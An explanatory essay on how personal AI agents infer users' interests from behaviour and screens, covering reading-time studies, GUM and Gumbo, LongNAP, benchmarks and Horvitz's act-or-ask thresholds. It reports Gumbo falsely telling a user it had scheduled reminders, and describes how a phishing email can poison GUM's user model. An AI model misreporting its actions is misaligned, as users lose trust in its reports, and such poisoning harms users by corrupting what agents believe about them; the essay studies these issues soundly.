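Morita and Shinoda (1994), in *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval*, wanted filters to rely less on users' descriptions of their own interests. *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (Oard and Kim, 2001) describes Morita and Shinoda's experiment, which followed eight people reading Usenet messages over six weeks and compared their reading times with their preferences. The participants showed a strong tendency to spend longer on messages that interested them.

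For *Implicit Interest Indicators* (2001), Claypool, Le and colleagues built a web browser that recorded mouse clicks, mouse movements, scrolling and time on the page, and asked users to rate each page as they left it. More than 80 people used it to view over 2,500 pages. Time on the page and the amount of scrolling both correlated strongly with the ratings, as did the two combined, but mouse clicks did not predict interest. In an experiment by Jung, also from 2001, however, clicks were the best predictor, and time and scrolling were poor ones.

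Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, followed fewer people in much more detail. They gave seven PhD students laptops that logged everything they did for fourteen weeks. The students listed their tasks, such as writing a dissertation, shopping or reading the news. Each week they assigned a selection of the pages they had viewed to these tasks and rated each page's usefulness for its task on a seven-point scale. They rated 4,845 pages in total.

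Only one of the seven students showed a statistically significant link between how long a page was on the screen and how useful it was. Display time varied significantly with the task for five of them. One student kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than pages about jobs. Kelly and Belkin concluded that an agent that uses display time alone to measure preference is likely to fail.

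### Why the results disagree

The range of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Morita and Shinoda's participants were all reading Usenet messages, whereas each of Kelly and Belkin's students had between 6 and 33 tasks. Suppose someone spends 60 seconds on a good news story and 40 on a dull one, and 20 seconds on a useful shopping page and 10 on a useless one. The better page gets more time within each task, but an agent that counts any page viewed for over 30 seconds as interesting would accept both news stories and reject both shopping pages.

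Kelly and Belkin's data do not confirm this explanation. When they analysed task, usefulness and time together, they still found no significant interaction. They had little chance of finding one, because dividing a student's pages among as many as 33 tasks and seven ratings left many combinations with few pages or none. The explanation has better support from a later experiment, in which White and Kelly (2006) tested four search algorithms that estimated a document's relevance from display time, and varied the cut-off between relevant and irrelevant by task and by user. *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features* reports that setting the cut-off by task improved the results.

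The studies also asked people different questions, as Claypool and colleagues compared time with interest, while Kelly and Belkin compared it with usefulness. A train timetable can be very useful even if it takes five seconds to read and isn't interesting. The students also rated pages up to a week after viewing them, when they may have remembered a page's usefulness better than how absorbing it was.

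The students' ratings also made any link with reading time hard to detect. Average usefulness ranged from 4.62 to 6.05 out of 7, and two students' ratings hardly varied. If someone rates nearly every page as fairly useful, there is little difference between pages for reading time to predict. The study is therefore better evidence against using one reading-time cut-off for every person and task than against any link between reading time and interest.

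Reading time was also hard to measure. Kelly and Belkin's software counted the time from one logged action to the next, so it could include minutes when the reader was in another room. The software on the laptops also failed repeatedly. The server that relayed the students' page requests provided a second set of times, but where both sets were available, the correlation between them was only 0.013. The researchers discarded the server's times and based their analysis on the remaining 58 per cent of the data. An agent that measures reading from a server may therefore be measuring something quite different from what happens on the screen.

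*Implicit Indicators for Interesting Web Pages* (2005) found that time on a page was related to interest whether or not people were looking at the monitor. Perhaps people are more likely to leave a page open if they mean to come back to it. The relationship holds across many pages, but an agent can still be badly wrong about any one of them.

### Fourteen minutes on one page

Suppose a woman has a 1,000-word page about pension transfers open for fourteen minutes, though it would take her about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed. She may be interested in the subject, stuck on a difficult paragraph, reading because her employer told her to, or away making lunch. The agent should respond differently in each case.

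| Explanation | Further evidence that would support it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | She follows links from the page and later reads about pensions without a prompt | Recommend related pages |
| Confusion | She scrolls back to one paragraph and searches for a term it uses | Find a simpler explanation |
| Duty | She came from a link in her employer's email, completes a form and never returns to the subject | Leave her profile unchanged |
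| Unattended screen | She scrolls for three minutes, then there is no input for eleven | Ignore the last eleven minutes |

If all four explanations make a fourteen-minute visit equally likely, the length of the visit doesn't help the agent choose between them. Another observation helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another.

For example, suppose, using invented figures, that the agent starts by giving each explanation a 25 per cent chance, and the woman opens the page again the next day. The chance of a return visit is 60 per cent if she is interested, 40 per cent if she is confused, and 10 per cent in each of the other cases. The agent multiplies each starting chance by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Interest rises to 50 per cent and confusion to 33, while duty and the unattended screen fall to about 8 each. If she then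 searches for "transfer value meaning", which has a 50 per cent chance if she is confused and 10 per cent otherwise, confusion rises to about 71 per cent. A return visit can therefore suggest interest until later evidence points to confusion.

Real cases overlap more than the table shows. She may start reading because her employer told her to and then become interested, or she may struggle with the page because she cares about her pension. She could also be working through the figures on paper during the eleven minutes without input.

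Combining several signals helps in practice. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* describes a workplace study in which an instrumented browser collected many measures of people's activity and their judgements of the pages they visited. The models that best predicted satisfaction with a page combined several measures, including clicks on search results and time spent. With access to the employer's email, a language model could also recognise the page as compulsory reading, which Letizia's keyword counts could not do. It would still miss a request made in person.

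### Attention and stated preference

Even if an agent could reliably detect attentive reading, it could not infer from this alone whether the person wanted more of the same. Social media companies have a lot of data on attention. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm selected with what its users said they wanted. In April 2023, the algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

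The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

People rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings were spread). They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so a designer who looked only at time would have concluded that users preferred the algorithm.

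The study doesn't isolate reading time, since lingering was only one of the ten kinds of engagement. Twitter's algorithm also served a company that wanted people to stay on the site, whereas a personal agent is supposed to serve its user. But an agent that treats attention as approval can make the same mistake without a commercial motive, as the imaginary smart pantry does when it orders larger bags of crisps.

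Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had already selected about half of them, so a larger pool might have given a different result.

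Ratings also take effort, and asking for them can interrupt reading, as Brown and Claypool noted in *Curious Browsers*. As a compromise, an agent can ask occasionally and use the answers to interpret the behaviour it observes. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with people's stated preferences and helps predict them. A personal agent might learn from a few dozen ratings that its user's long visits to cookery pages usually mean she is interested, while her long visits to political pages usually don't.

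## How do current agents build a picture of a person from everything on the screen?

The MIT calendar agent recorded only the thirty-two details of each invitation that its designers had chosen. Letizia counted the words on web pages but had no access to its user's email. Agents of that period mostly worked inside one application and had only the features that somebody had written code to extract. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, have largely removed both limits. Such a model can read a screenshot of an inbox, a spreadsheet or a bank statement, so designers no longer have to decide beforehand which details to record. Every application also appears on the same screen, so one agent can follow a task from a message to a calendar to an online shop.

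In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built the General User Model (GUM) on this ability. GUM turns whatever a person does on a computer into written statements about that person, and the researchers' assistant, Gumbo, uses those statements to make suggestions. When the first author received a wedding invitation, Gumbo looked for somewhere to rent a suit within the author's budget. A mail agent could have found the invitation but would have had no information about the budget.

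GUM can use new kinds of information without special code. The first author exported a log of gym sessions and daily step counts as text files and gave them to GUM unchanged. GUM inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that the author was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise.

Giving up hand-picked features makes an agent's mistakes harder to trace. When the MIT agent misjudged an invitation, anyone could go through the thirty-two details and find that the relevant one was missing. A vision-language model also leaves things out when it describes a screen, but nobody has a list of what it omits.

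### From screenshot to statement

GUM stores propositions, which are plain English sentences about the user, whereas the MIT agents stored situation-action pairs. While the first author was writing the GUM paper, some of GUM's propositions were that the author was resolving an adviser's comments (confidence 0.7) and struggling with the technical evaluation (0.5).

When the user types, clicks or moves the mouse, GUM takes a screenshot. A vision-language model transcribes the changes on the screen and describes what the user did over up to ten consecutive screenshots. The later steps use only this text.

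The text then goes through a privacy audit, which decides whether GUM should keep it. The audit follows Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting. A language model looks up what GUM already has about the user's habits of disclosure, then judges whether the information is new, what type it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether it should go any further. If a professor types a banking password, and earlier propositions state that he discusses money only with his spouse, the audit should block that text.

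If the text passes, a language model explains how it relates to the user and then writes a proposition. GUM's screenshots showed the first author switching between a draft and an ice cream recipe video. The model reasoned that the author seemed distracted, and wrote that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing".

The model also rates its evidence for the proposition from 1 to 10, and GUM converts the rating to a confidence between 0 and 1. The prompt tells the model to rate conservatively, because an application may have been on the screen for only a second. Agents that learned from what their users read also had difficulty telling whether a user had paid attention to something or it had only been on the screen. GUM addresses this problem with the instruction and doesn't measure how long the user looked.

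GUM also gives each proposition a decay score, which sets how fast it goes out of date. "User is eating ice cream" is soon false, while "User is a Ph.D. student" may stay true for years. When GUM searches its propositions, it multiplies each one's relevance by e^(−2*dt*), where *d* is the decay and *t* is the proposition's age in days. If GUM divides the decay scores by ten, a proposition with a score of 4 keeps about 45 per cent of its relevance after a day, and one with a score of 1 keeps about 82 per cent. After a week, even the second keeps only about a quarter, so a lasting fact must keep appearing on the screen to stay near the top of the results. However, the paper is inconsistent about the scale. Elsewhere it gives the Ph.D. proposition a decay of 1.0 and describes that as slow, but the formula would then remove 86 per cent of its relevance in a day.

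Before adding a new proposition, GUM retrieves related ones. It first matches words, giving more weight to rare words, much as Letizia did. It favours recent propositions and avoids picking several with nearly the same meaning. A language model then labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition, and GUM may revise those that overlap with it.

### How a proposition changes

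In the revision step, a language model receives the old and new propositions, together with the observations behind them, and writes a replacement. Shaikh and colleagues show what happened to the one about ice cream:

| | Proposition | Confidence | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing | 6 | 4 |
| New | User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting | 6 | 2 |
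| Revised | User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes | 10 | 1 |

The revision is useful because it connects events in two applications, which an agent confined to one of them could not have done. It also replaces two things the user did with a broader claim about what the user is like. That claim includes an interpretation, since people can send a recipe during a meeting without being distracted by it, yet the confidence rose from 6 to the maximum. The author admits to the weakness for ice cream, so the claim was correct here, but two moderately certain events are weak evidence for a habit.

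Contradictory evidence can lower a proposition's confidence. If the confidence falls to zero, GUM keeps the proposition for the user to inspect but normally leaves it out of search results.

### How often the propositions were true

To test GUM, Shaikh and colleagues asked 18 people to export the last 200 messages from their main Gmail inboxes. GUM processed each person's messages in order. Each participant then judged whether propositions about them were true, with ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. The researchers chose propositions with a range of confidence levels.

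Participants judged 76 per cent of the full system's propositions accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Some of the accurate ones would fit almost anybody, such as that the participant valued privacy or knew that investments can lose money. The researchers recognised that a program can easily be accurate by stating the obvious, so they also asked participants which version's propositions they preferred. Participants chose the full system's in 62 per cent of its comparisons. The researchers didn't test whether people would also accept propositions drawn from a stranger's inbox, which would have shown how much of the accuracy depended on knowing the particular person.

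The researchers measured the accuracy of the confidence levels with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence in each proposition and its outcome, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false. A program that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

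GUM scored 0.17, and the researchers call it well calibrated. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18 on the same material. However, such a program would need the average accuracy in advance, and its identical confidence values would not show users which propositions to trust. Most of GUM's error came from underconfidence, which makes an assistant miss chances to help but is usually better than acting on a false belief.

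The reduced versions were nearly as accurate as the full one. A version that wrote propositions from one email at a time, with no retrieval or revision, reached 74 per cent. A version that revised propositions but could consult only the most recent ones reached 73 per cent, but its Brier score was 0.36, worse than if it had always assigned a probability of 0.5. The researchers suspect that related emails often arrive far apart, so the revision step had the wrong propositions to work with. A language model can evidently write a plausible sentence about someone from a single message. GUM's retrieval and revision steps mainly help to determine how far to trust that sentence.

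### Phishing and the privacy audit

Participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180 propositions as violating their privacy. One person was surprised that GUM had named some of their friends. Another, who flagged three, described a proposition based on a phishing message. GUM had mistaken the scammer's bait for the participant's own interest and given the false proposition fairly high confidence.

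The MIT mail agent was less vulnerable to this mistake because it learned from what users did with their messages, such as deleting a scam. GUM also treats the content of a message as evidence about the person who receives it, so a stranger can influence the user model by sending an email. An attacker could use this to add false information to the model, which would then reach every application that relied on it. Shaikh and colleagues suggest asking users to confirm anything that seems out of character, or screening the input as a spam filter does.

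In a later trial, the audit failed in a different way, letting GUM keep information on sensitive topics because a participant had viewed them and discussed them with other people. The participant wanted a stricter standard and a way to check the audit's decisions. Telling a friend about an illness does not give a program permission to keep a record of it. When GUM is new, the audit also has few propositions about the user's disclosure habits to draw on.

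The audit also comes after a vision-language model has read the screen, so it controls only what GUM stores. The designers therefore ran the models on their own servers. *CAPED* (2026) describes a filter that acts earlier, for agents that operate a phone. Before a screenshot goes to a remote model, software on the phone hides whatever the current task doesn't require. In a test with 28 tasks and planted private information, this substantially reduced leaks but made the agent somewhat less useful. The approach suits an agent told to book a table, since a bank balance is plainly irrelevant to that task. It suits GUM less well, because GUM has no particular task and almost anything on the screen might help to describe its user.

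### Gumbo on five people's screens

Gumbo generates five possible suggestions for each new proposition. It uses a language model's estimates to weigh the likely benefit of each suggestion against the disruption of interrupting the user, and it shows at most one suggestion a minute. It also tries to do some of the work in advance if the action has no irreversible effects, so it can search for suit rentals but not order a suit.

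Five people used Gumbo for five days. It only observed on the first day and made suggestions on the other four. The participants were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, because few people would let a stranger's program record their screens.

They judged 79 per cent of the sampled propositions accurate, a little more than in the email study. The Brier score was worse, at 0.28, although GUM had more information from the screen than from email. Shaikh and colleagues again describe GUM as calibrated and attribute the errors to underconfidence, but giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5 would have scored better.

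Participants rated 25 per cent of Gumbo's suggestions strong or excellent (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale). For one participant, who was moving across the country with a roommate, Gumbo inferred their budget and destination, planned backwards from the moving date and found moving companies, although half the relevant conversation was not in English. For another, who enjoyed planning trips, it suggested a few ideas for a honeymoon and did not plan the rest. Every participant was excited about at least one suggestion, and two of the five wanted to keep using the program.

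Another 21 per cent of the suggestions were on the right track but failed in execution. Gumbo told one participant that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, but it could not schedule anything. For another, it wrote an outline connecting a podcast to the participant's research without having listened to the podcast. The participant called the connections "total garbage", but the suggestion prompted them to finally listen to the podcast. These failures came from Gumbo's limited tools, and later agents can do much more on a computer. Participants also commonly complained that the weaker suggestions were for things they had already done or were just finishing, which better tools would not fix.

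Accurate propositions could also be unwelcome. GUM correctly concluded that one participant was unhappy at work and that another was struggling to fix bugs. One person felt judged, while another found it validating that GUM had noticed the stress of unread messages. A third would have hidden the propositions about ability and kept only the suggestions. Users could edit or delete any proposition, but GUM did not depend on these corrections. Shao and colleagues, who use GUM's propositions as part of Coco's long-term memory on the user's own machine, note that users have not confirmed the propositions.

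### Predicting the next two minutes

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) returns to the older goal of predicting what a user will do. Its model, LongNAP, receives a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next 8. LongNAP writes its predictions in free text and has to allow for almost anything the person might do, whereas the MIT calendar agent chose among a handful of responses to an invitation.

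The data included 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people's phones, covering more than 1,800 hours of use over four weeks in March and April 2021. A vision-language model converted the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. Each description covered about 15 seconds on average, so a forecast of eight actions extends roughly two minutes ahead.

LongNAP makes a prediction in two stages. Suppose a researcher has just opened some harsh reviews of a paper. The model first writes a guess, perhaps that the researcher will revise the paper, and uses it to search a memory of earlier observations and its own earlier reasoning. The search might return notes that this person puts off writing, prefers to message on Slack and delegates work to co-authors. LongNAP then revises its guess and predicts that the researcher will look through some experiments, open Slack and message the co-authors.

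LongNAP is trained on its user's behaviour. It makes four attempts at each prediction, and a separate language model scores them by comparing them with what the person did next. Training makes LongNAP more likely to produce reasoning and predictions like those that scored well. LongNAP also saves the reasoning behind the best attempt in its memory for later use.

The researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each person on two weeks of data, used the third week to choose the best version and tested it on the fourth. The average score was 0.38 out of 1. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model given examples from the person's history, scored 0.27. The small model underlying LongNAP scored 0.21 when trained only to imitate the recorded actions. In tests on five of the users, removing the written reasoning lowered LongNAP's average score to 0.30, and removing the retrieval lowered it to 0.32. A single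 model trained on ten people and tested on five others beat Gemini by only 13 per cent, so much of the benefit came from learning about the particular person.

LongNAP's predictions were well aligned with what the person did 17.1 per cent of the time, by the researchers' standard. The researchers measured the model's confidence by having it make 20 predictions for the same moment and checking how similar they were. In the tenth of cases with the closest agreement, about 26 per cent of predictions were well aligned, so an assistant that acted only on those would still be wrong about three times in four.

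### What the judge measures

The judge reads the predicted and actual lists of actions and rates their overall similarity from 0 to 1. A prediction counts as well aligned if it scores at least 0.5, which roughly means that the main actions match, though some details or their order may differ. In one case, the prediction was that a person would examine charts of an experiment. The person looked at the charts but then switched to another program, and the judge gave the prediction 0.6.

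LongNAP can score low even when it has understood the situation. In one case, a person clicked on eight properties on a map, one after another. LongNAP predicted that the person would browse rental listings on the map and adjust the price filter, and scored 0.20. An assistant could have used that prediction to offer useful help with house-hunting. The 17 per cent figure therefore probably understates how often the model identified the right general activity.

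Other features of the test may make LongNAP look better than it is. The same judge supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so the model could have learned what the judge scores highly as well as the users' habits. Shaikh and colleagues checked this by comparing predictions themselves, and preferred LongNAP's in 79 per cent of the comparisons that included it. This supports the ranking of the methods, but doesn't show how often the predictions were good enough to use. A model also wrote the descriptions that served as correct answers. In a test on desktop recordings, descriptions made without keyboard and mouse data averaged only 0.60 for similarity to human ones. The phone records also lacked this data.

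The most predictable people may not be the ones who need help. One participant used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. LongNAP scored 0.46 for this person, which tied for its highest result, but Gemini scored 0.42 without any training on the person's data.

### Describing a person and forecasting an action

GUM's 76 per cent and LongNAP's 17 per cent are not comparable. GUM's propositions about a person are either true or false, and vague ones are easier to get right. "She is planning a move" can be true for two months, whatever she does in the next two minutes. LongNAP's forecast of eight actions can be wrong in many ways, and in most of them a description of the person would still be correct.

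The two targets also need different kinds of checking. Only the user can say whether she is unhappy at work, and asking her about hundreds of such statements would take away much of the convenience of learning by observation. The agent can check a forecast without asking her, by waiting to see what happens. Forecasts are therefore much better for training, but an agent trained on them learns only what helps it predict behaviour on the screen.

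LongNAP writes descriptions of its users, such as the note about putting off writing, but its reward depends only on its predictions. A false explanation that leads to correct predictions will therefore stay in its memory. Shaikh and colleagues leave evaluating the accuracy of these explanations to future work. Their accuracy matters if someone uses the descriptions for another purpose, such as drafting a message to the user's manager.

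It also matters if the agent acts on its forecasts. The researchers released a simple assistant called SleepWalk, which has another agent carry out the actions LongNAP predicts. They acknowledge that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them do it. An assistant using a GUM proposition about the same habit could at least suggest starting earlier.

Some later projects combine the two approaches. In *Act2Intention* (2026), an agent infers the user's current intention from a series of actions on a phone, then predicts the next intention before acting. Its dataset contains 72,511 intentions across 52 apps. *MemU-Bench* (2026) tests a more basic ability, finding a specific fact in a long history of phone use. Its 118 tasks deliberately leave out details that the agent must recover from the user's past activity. A good description of the user's tastes won't help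 with a task that depends on an address they looked up three weeks ago.

### How newer models fare

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the digital lives of 200 users. The test contains no screenshots. Its data began as more than a million records of people liking, watching or skipping social media posts, which GPT-5.5 expanded into written posts, chats, messages and calendars. A system answers each question using only what happened before a certain moment.

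The best overall score, by Claude Opus 4.8, was 53.7 per cent. The average conceals large differences between tasks, as the ranges across the eight set-ups show:

| Task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Responding appropriately after a preference has changed | 57–80% |
| Ranking the post the user will engage with next | 25–35% |
| Warning the user about a likely mistake | 8–13% |

The first task depends mostly on describing the user as they are now, and the second on forecasting an action. The gap between the scores resembles the one between GUM and LongNAP, and again the scores measure different things. In the forecasting task, the system ranks 16 posts and gets full credit for putting the right one first, less for second place, and none below fifth. If only one post earns credit, a random order would score about 18 per cent on average, so 25 to 35 per cent is a modest improvement on chance.

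The data may also make forecasting harder than it would be for one real person. Each "user" is a mixture of about ten people with similar interests, combined to protect their privacy. The person who likes the next post may therefore not be the one who produced most of the relevant history, so a system could guess wrong even if it understood all ten people well.

The warnings are harder because the system has to detect a conflict without being asked. For example, a user's calendar might show a flight from New York's JFK airport while the user is asking a chatbot about trains to Newark, which has a different airport. These scores are for models available in August 2026, and later ones may do better.

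Jiang and colleagues required much more evidence than GUM did before treating something as a lasting preference. Explicit actions, such as likes, counted for one point each and had to total 20. Implicit evidence, such as watching a video to the end, counted for half a point and had to total 50 points, or 100 separate events. GUM reached certainty about the ice cream after two events. A threshold of 100 events would be impractical for a personal agent meant to be useful in its first week, but it shows how much repetition a careful designer may want before treating behaviour as a preference.

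Preferences also expire, and systems often kept using them after they had. GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated preference in 51 per cent of the relevant tests when it used Mem0, a commercial memory program that stores short facts and retrieves the closest matches. It did so in 26 per cent when it used a summary of the user that it had written and updated itself. Typical mistakes included bringing up a cruise or a car shipment after the user had finished with it. GUM's decay score addresses this problem, but when the language model writes a proposition, it has to guess how long the proposition will last.

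A written summary can leave out details that an agent later needs. Although GPT-5.5 gave better personalised answers with its summary than with the full history (58 per cent against 47), its score for finding a half-remembered post fell from 49 per cent with the full history to 6 with the summary, because the details had gone. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on records of everyday app use and found that retrieving detailed records consistently worked better than using compressed memory. It also found that larger models and longer histories did not guarantee better results. GUM sensibly links each proposition to the observations behind it, so an agent can use the short statement for most purposes and look up the original observations when the details matter.

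A model that keeps everything may also mention a true fact at the wrong time. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's interest in cosmetic surgery. In tests involving a sensitive event in the user's life, Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 37 per cent of cases with the full history and 6.5 per cent with a summary. Removing the sensitive events from the full history improved restraint by 5.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 for Gemini. Both models still misused other personal information, such as a preference the user had told them to leave out.

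## When should an agent act, ask or stay silent?

The MIT agents compared their confidence in a prediction with two thresholds, which Maes and Kozierok named "tell-me" and "do-it". If confidence was below the tell-me threshold, the agent did nothing. If it was between the two, the agent suggested the action, and the user could accept it or do something else. If it was above the do-it threshold, the agent acted without asking and added the action to a report, where the user could tell it not to do the same thing again. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action.

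Suppose a user sets tell-me at 0.3 and do-it at 0.9 for filing. If the agent predicts with a confidence of 0.94 that she would file a message, it files the message itself. It leaves the message about the hockey pool, with a confidence of 0.04, where it is. If she sets do-it at 0.99 for deleting, the agent will suggest a deletion at a confidence of 0.94 but won't carry it out. As with CAP's rules, raising a threshold increases accuracy but reduces coverage.

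The thresholds gave users control, but users had no help in choosing the numbers. Whether a do-it threshold of 0.9 is cautious enough depends on the damage a mistake would do. The choice was even harder because the MIT agents' confidence was not a probability.

### Deriving a threshold from costs and benefits

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), showed how to calculate the threshold. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the agent either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good it is for the user. The expected utility of acting, or of doing nothing, is the average of the utilities of its two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent should choose the option with the higher expected utility.

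The calculation is simpler if doing nothing counts as zero. Let *B* be the benefit of performing an action the user wants, and *C* the cost of performing one she doesn't want, both compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that she wants the action, the expected gain from acting is:

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

The agent should act when this is above zero, which means when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the rule is:

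act when *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If filing a message correctly saves a second and moving a misfiled one back takes a second, *B* and *C* are both 1, and the agent should file when its probability of being right is above 0.5. Accepting a meeting also saves little time, but wrongly accepting one may mean an apology and a new round of scheduling. If the harm of a wrong acceptance is nine times the benefit of a correct one, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9.

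| Action | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Expected gain if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a message | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Accept a meeting | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | −1 |

An agent that is 80 per cent sure in both cases should therefore file the message and leave the meeting alone. Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters, so the user needs to estimate roughly how many correct actions would make up for one mistake, without measuring either quantity in money or minutes.

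The threshold changes with the circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises *C* and the threshold. A larger screen lowers *C*, because an unwanted window covers less of her work. When she is in a hurry, going without help she wants does more harm, which raises *B* and lowers the threshold. These effects can conflict, since people in a hurry are often concentrating too.

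The rule assumes that the agent may act if acting is likely to benefit the user, even without her permission. A user who never wants the agent to accept meetings for her could set *C* very high, but it would be better to forbid the action outright.

The rule also considers each action separately. Shaikh and colleagues applied it in Gumbo and found that it still allowed too many suggestions. Each might have been worth an interruption on its own, but the tenth interruption in five minutes is more annoying than the first. They therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute.

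### Asking first

An agent can also ask the user what she wants. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is less helpful than doing what she wants, because she has to answer it.

Suppose asking has a value of 0.8 if the user wants the action and −0.2 if she doesn't. Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.8 × *p* is greater than 0.2 × (1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking only when *p* is above 0.8 for filing and above about 0.98 for the meeting.

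| Action | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a message | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Accept a meeting | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |

The thresholds for acting were 0.5 and 0.9 when the only alternative was to do nothing. They rise when the agent can also ask, because asking is a better alternative. These thresholds have the same form as the MIT agents' tell-me and do-it thresholds, but their values follow from costs and benefits. Horvitz noted that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly assuming something about those costs and benefits.

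If a question is disruptive enough, asking is never the best choice. For example, a question about filing a message might break the user's concentration, so that asking is worth only 0.4 when she wants the message filed and −0.6 when she doesn't. Asking would then be better than silence only when *p*, the probability that she wants it filed, is above 0.6, and in that case the agent should file the message without asking.

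A survey, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), adds that an answer is valuable only if it could change what the agent does next. An agent that would file a message whatever the user replied has little reason to ask. Waiting can also be valuable, because the agent may get better evidence before it has to choose. For instance, an agent that is unsure about a meeting invitation at nine may find at ten that the user has booked a train for the day of the meeting.

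### LookOut

Horvitz used this approach in LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment using the dates and times in the message. She could correct the details before saving it.

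Much of LookOut's design made mistakes less disruptive, which allows an agent to act when it is less likely that the user wants help. If LookOut couldn't find an exact time in the message, it showed the most relevant day, week or month instead of guessing. If the user ignored a question, it disappeared after a while, but it stayed longer if she was more likely to want help. Users could also run LookOut manually and have it display a red tick whenever it would otherwise have acted, so they could check its decisions before letting it do anything.

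LookOut also had to avoid interrupting too early. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. It could also learn an individual user's timing.

LookOut estimated the probability with a text classifier, which Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Its estimates therefore assumed that half of all messages were relevant, and would be wrong for a user whose mail was different. If only a tenth of her messages concern scheduling, a message to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 has a true probability of about 0.31. Without a correction, LookOut would act on messages whose true probability was well below the user's threshold. It kept learning from her mail, counting a message as relevant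 if she opened the calendar soon after reading it, which should have reduced the error. Horvitz gave no figures for LookOut's accuracy or for the time it saved.

Users could change the costs and benefits in LookOut or set the two thresholds themselves. *Making Agents Less Annoying* describes a similar "volume control" in Lumière, an earlier Horvitz project. It let users change how likely it had to be that they needed help before the program offered any. The paper calls this ironic, because Microsoft derived its much-criticised Office Assistant from Lumière.

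### How Coco decides

Coco, the desktop agent that Shao and colleagues built, uses an observer model on the user's own computer to decide when to offer help. The model reads recent screenshots and a record of the user's clicks and typing. It then writes down what she has been doing, what she is probably trying to achieve, whether to offer help, and why. Its instructions are to offer help only when the benefit clearly outweighs the disruption. This is Horvitz's comparison in words, with no numerical threshold and no probability or measure of disruption that the user could adjust.

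Coco saves these notes in long-term memory and uses GUM's method to derive propositions about the user from them. For its next decision, the observer model receives the latest notes and the most relevant propositions. It can therefore take into account that she has been correcting calendar entries one by one for ten minutes, even if the current screenshots show only one entry.

When the observer model triggers an offer of help, Coco shows a small pop-up with a short description, which the user clicks to see the full suggestion. A second model, which may run in the cloud, prepares the help and can search Coco's memory, so a mistaken offer can expose private information as well as interrupt the user.

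Coco treats a click on the pop-up as evidence that the offer was right, and a dismissal as evidence that it was wrong. After a wrong decision, a model on the user's computer writes a corrected version of the note with the opposite decision. Coco learns from the notes either by training a small set of extra weights for the observer model (LoRA) or by editing a list of up to 50 plain-language rules in the model's instructions.

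One of the researchers used Coco for a week, and its rules became more specific. By the second day, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" in a document often meant help was welcome. By the fifth, it had learned to help when the researcher was filling in a TODO, but not when scrolling through the whole document. By the seventh, it also stayed silent while the researcher worked verified material into the text. A user can read and dispute rules like these, but can't do the same with changes to a model's weights.

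### The drift towards silence

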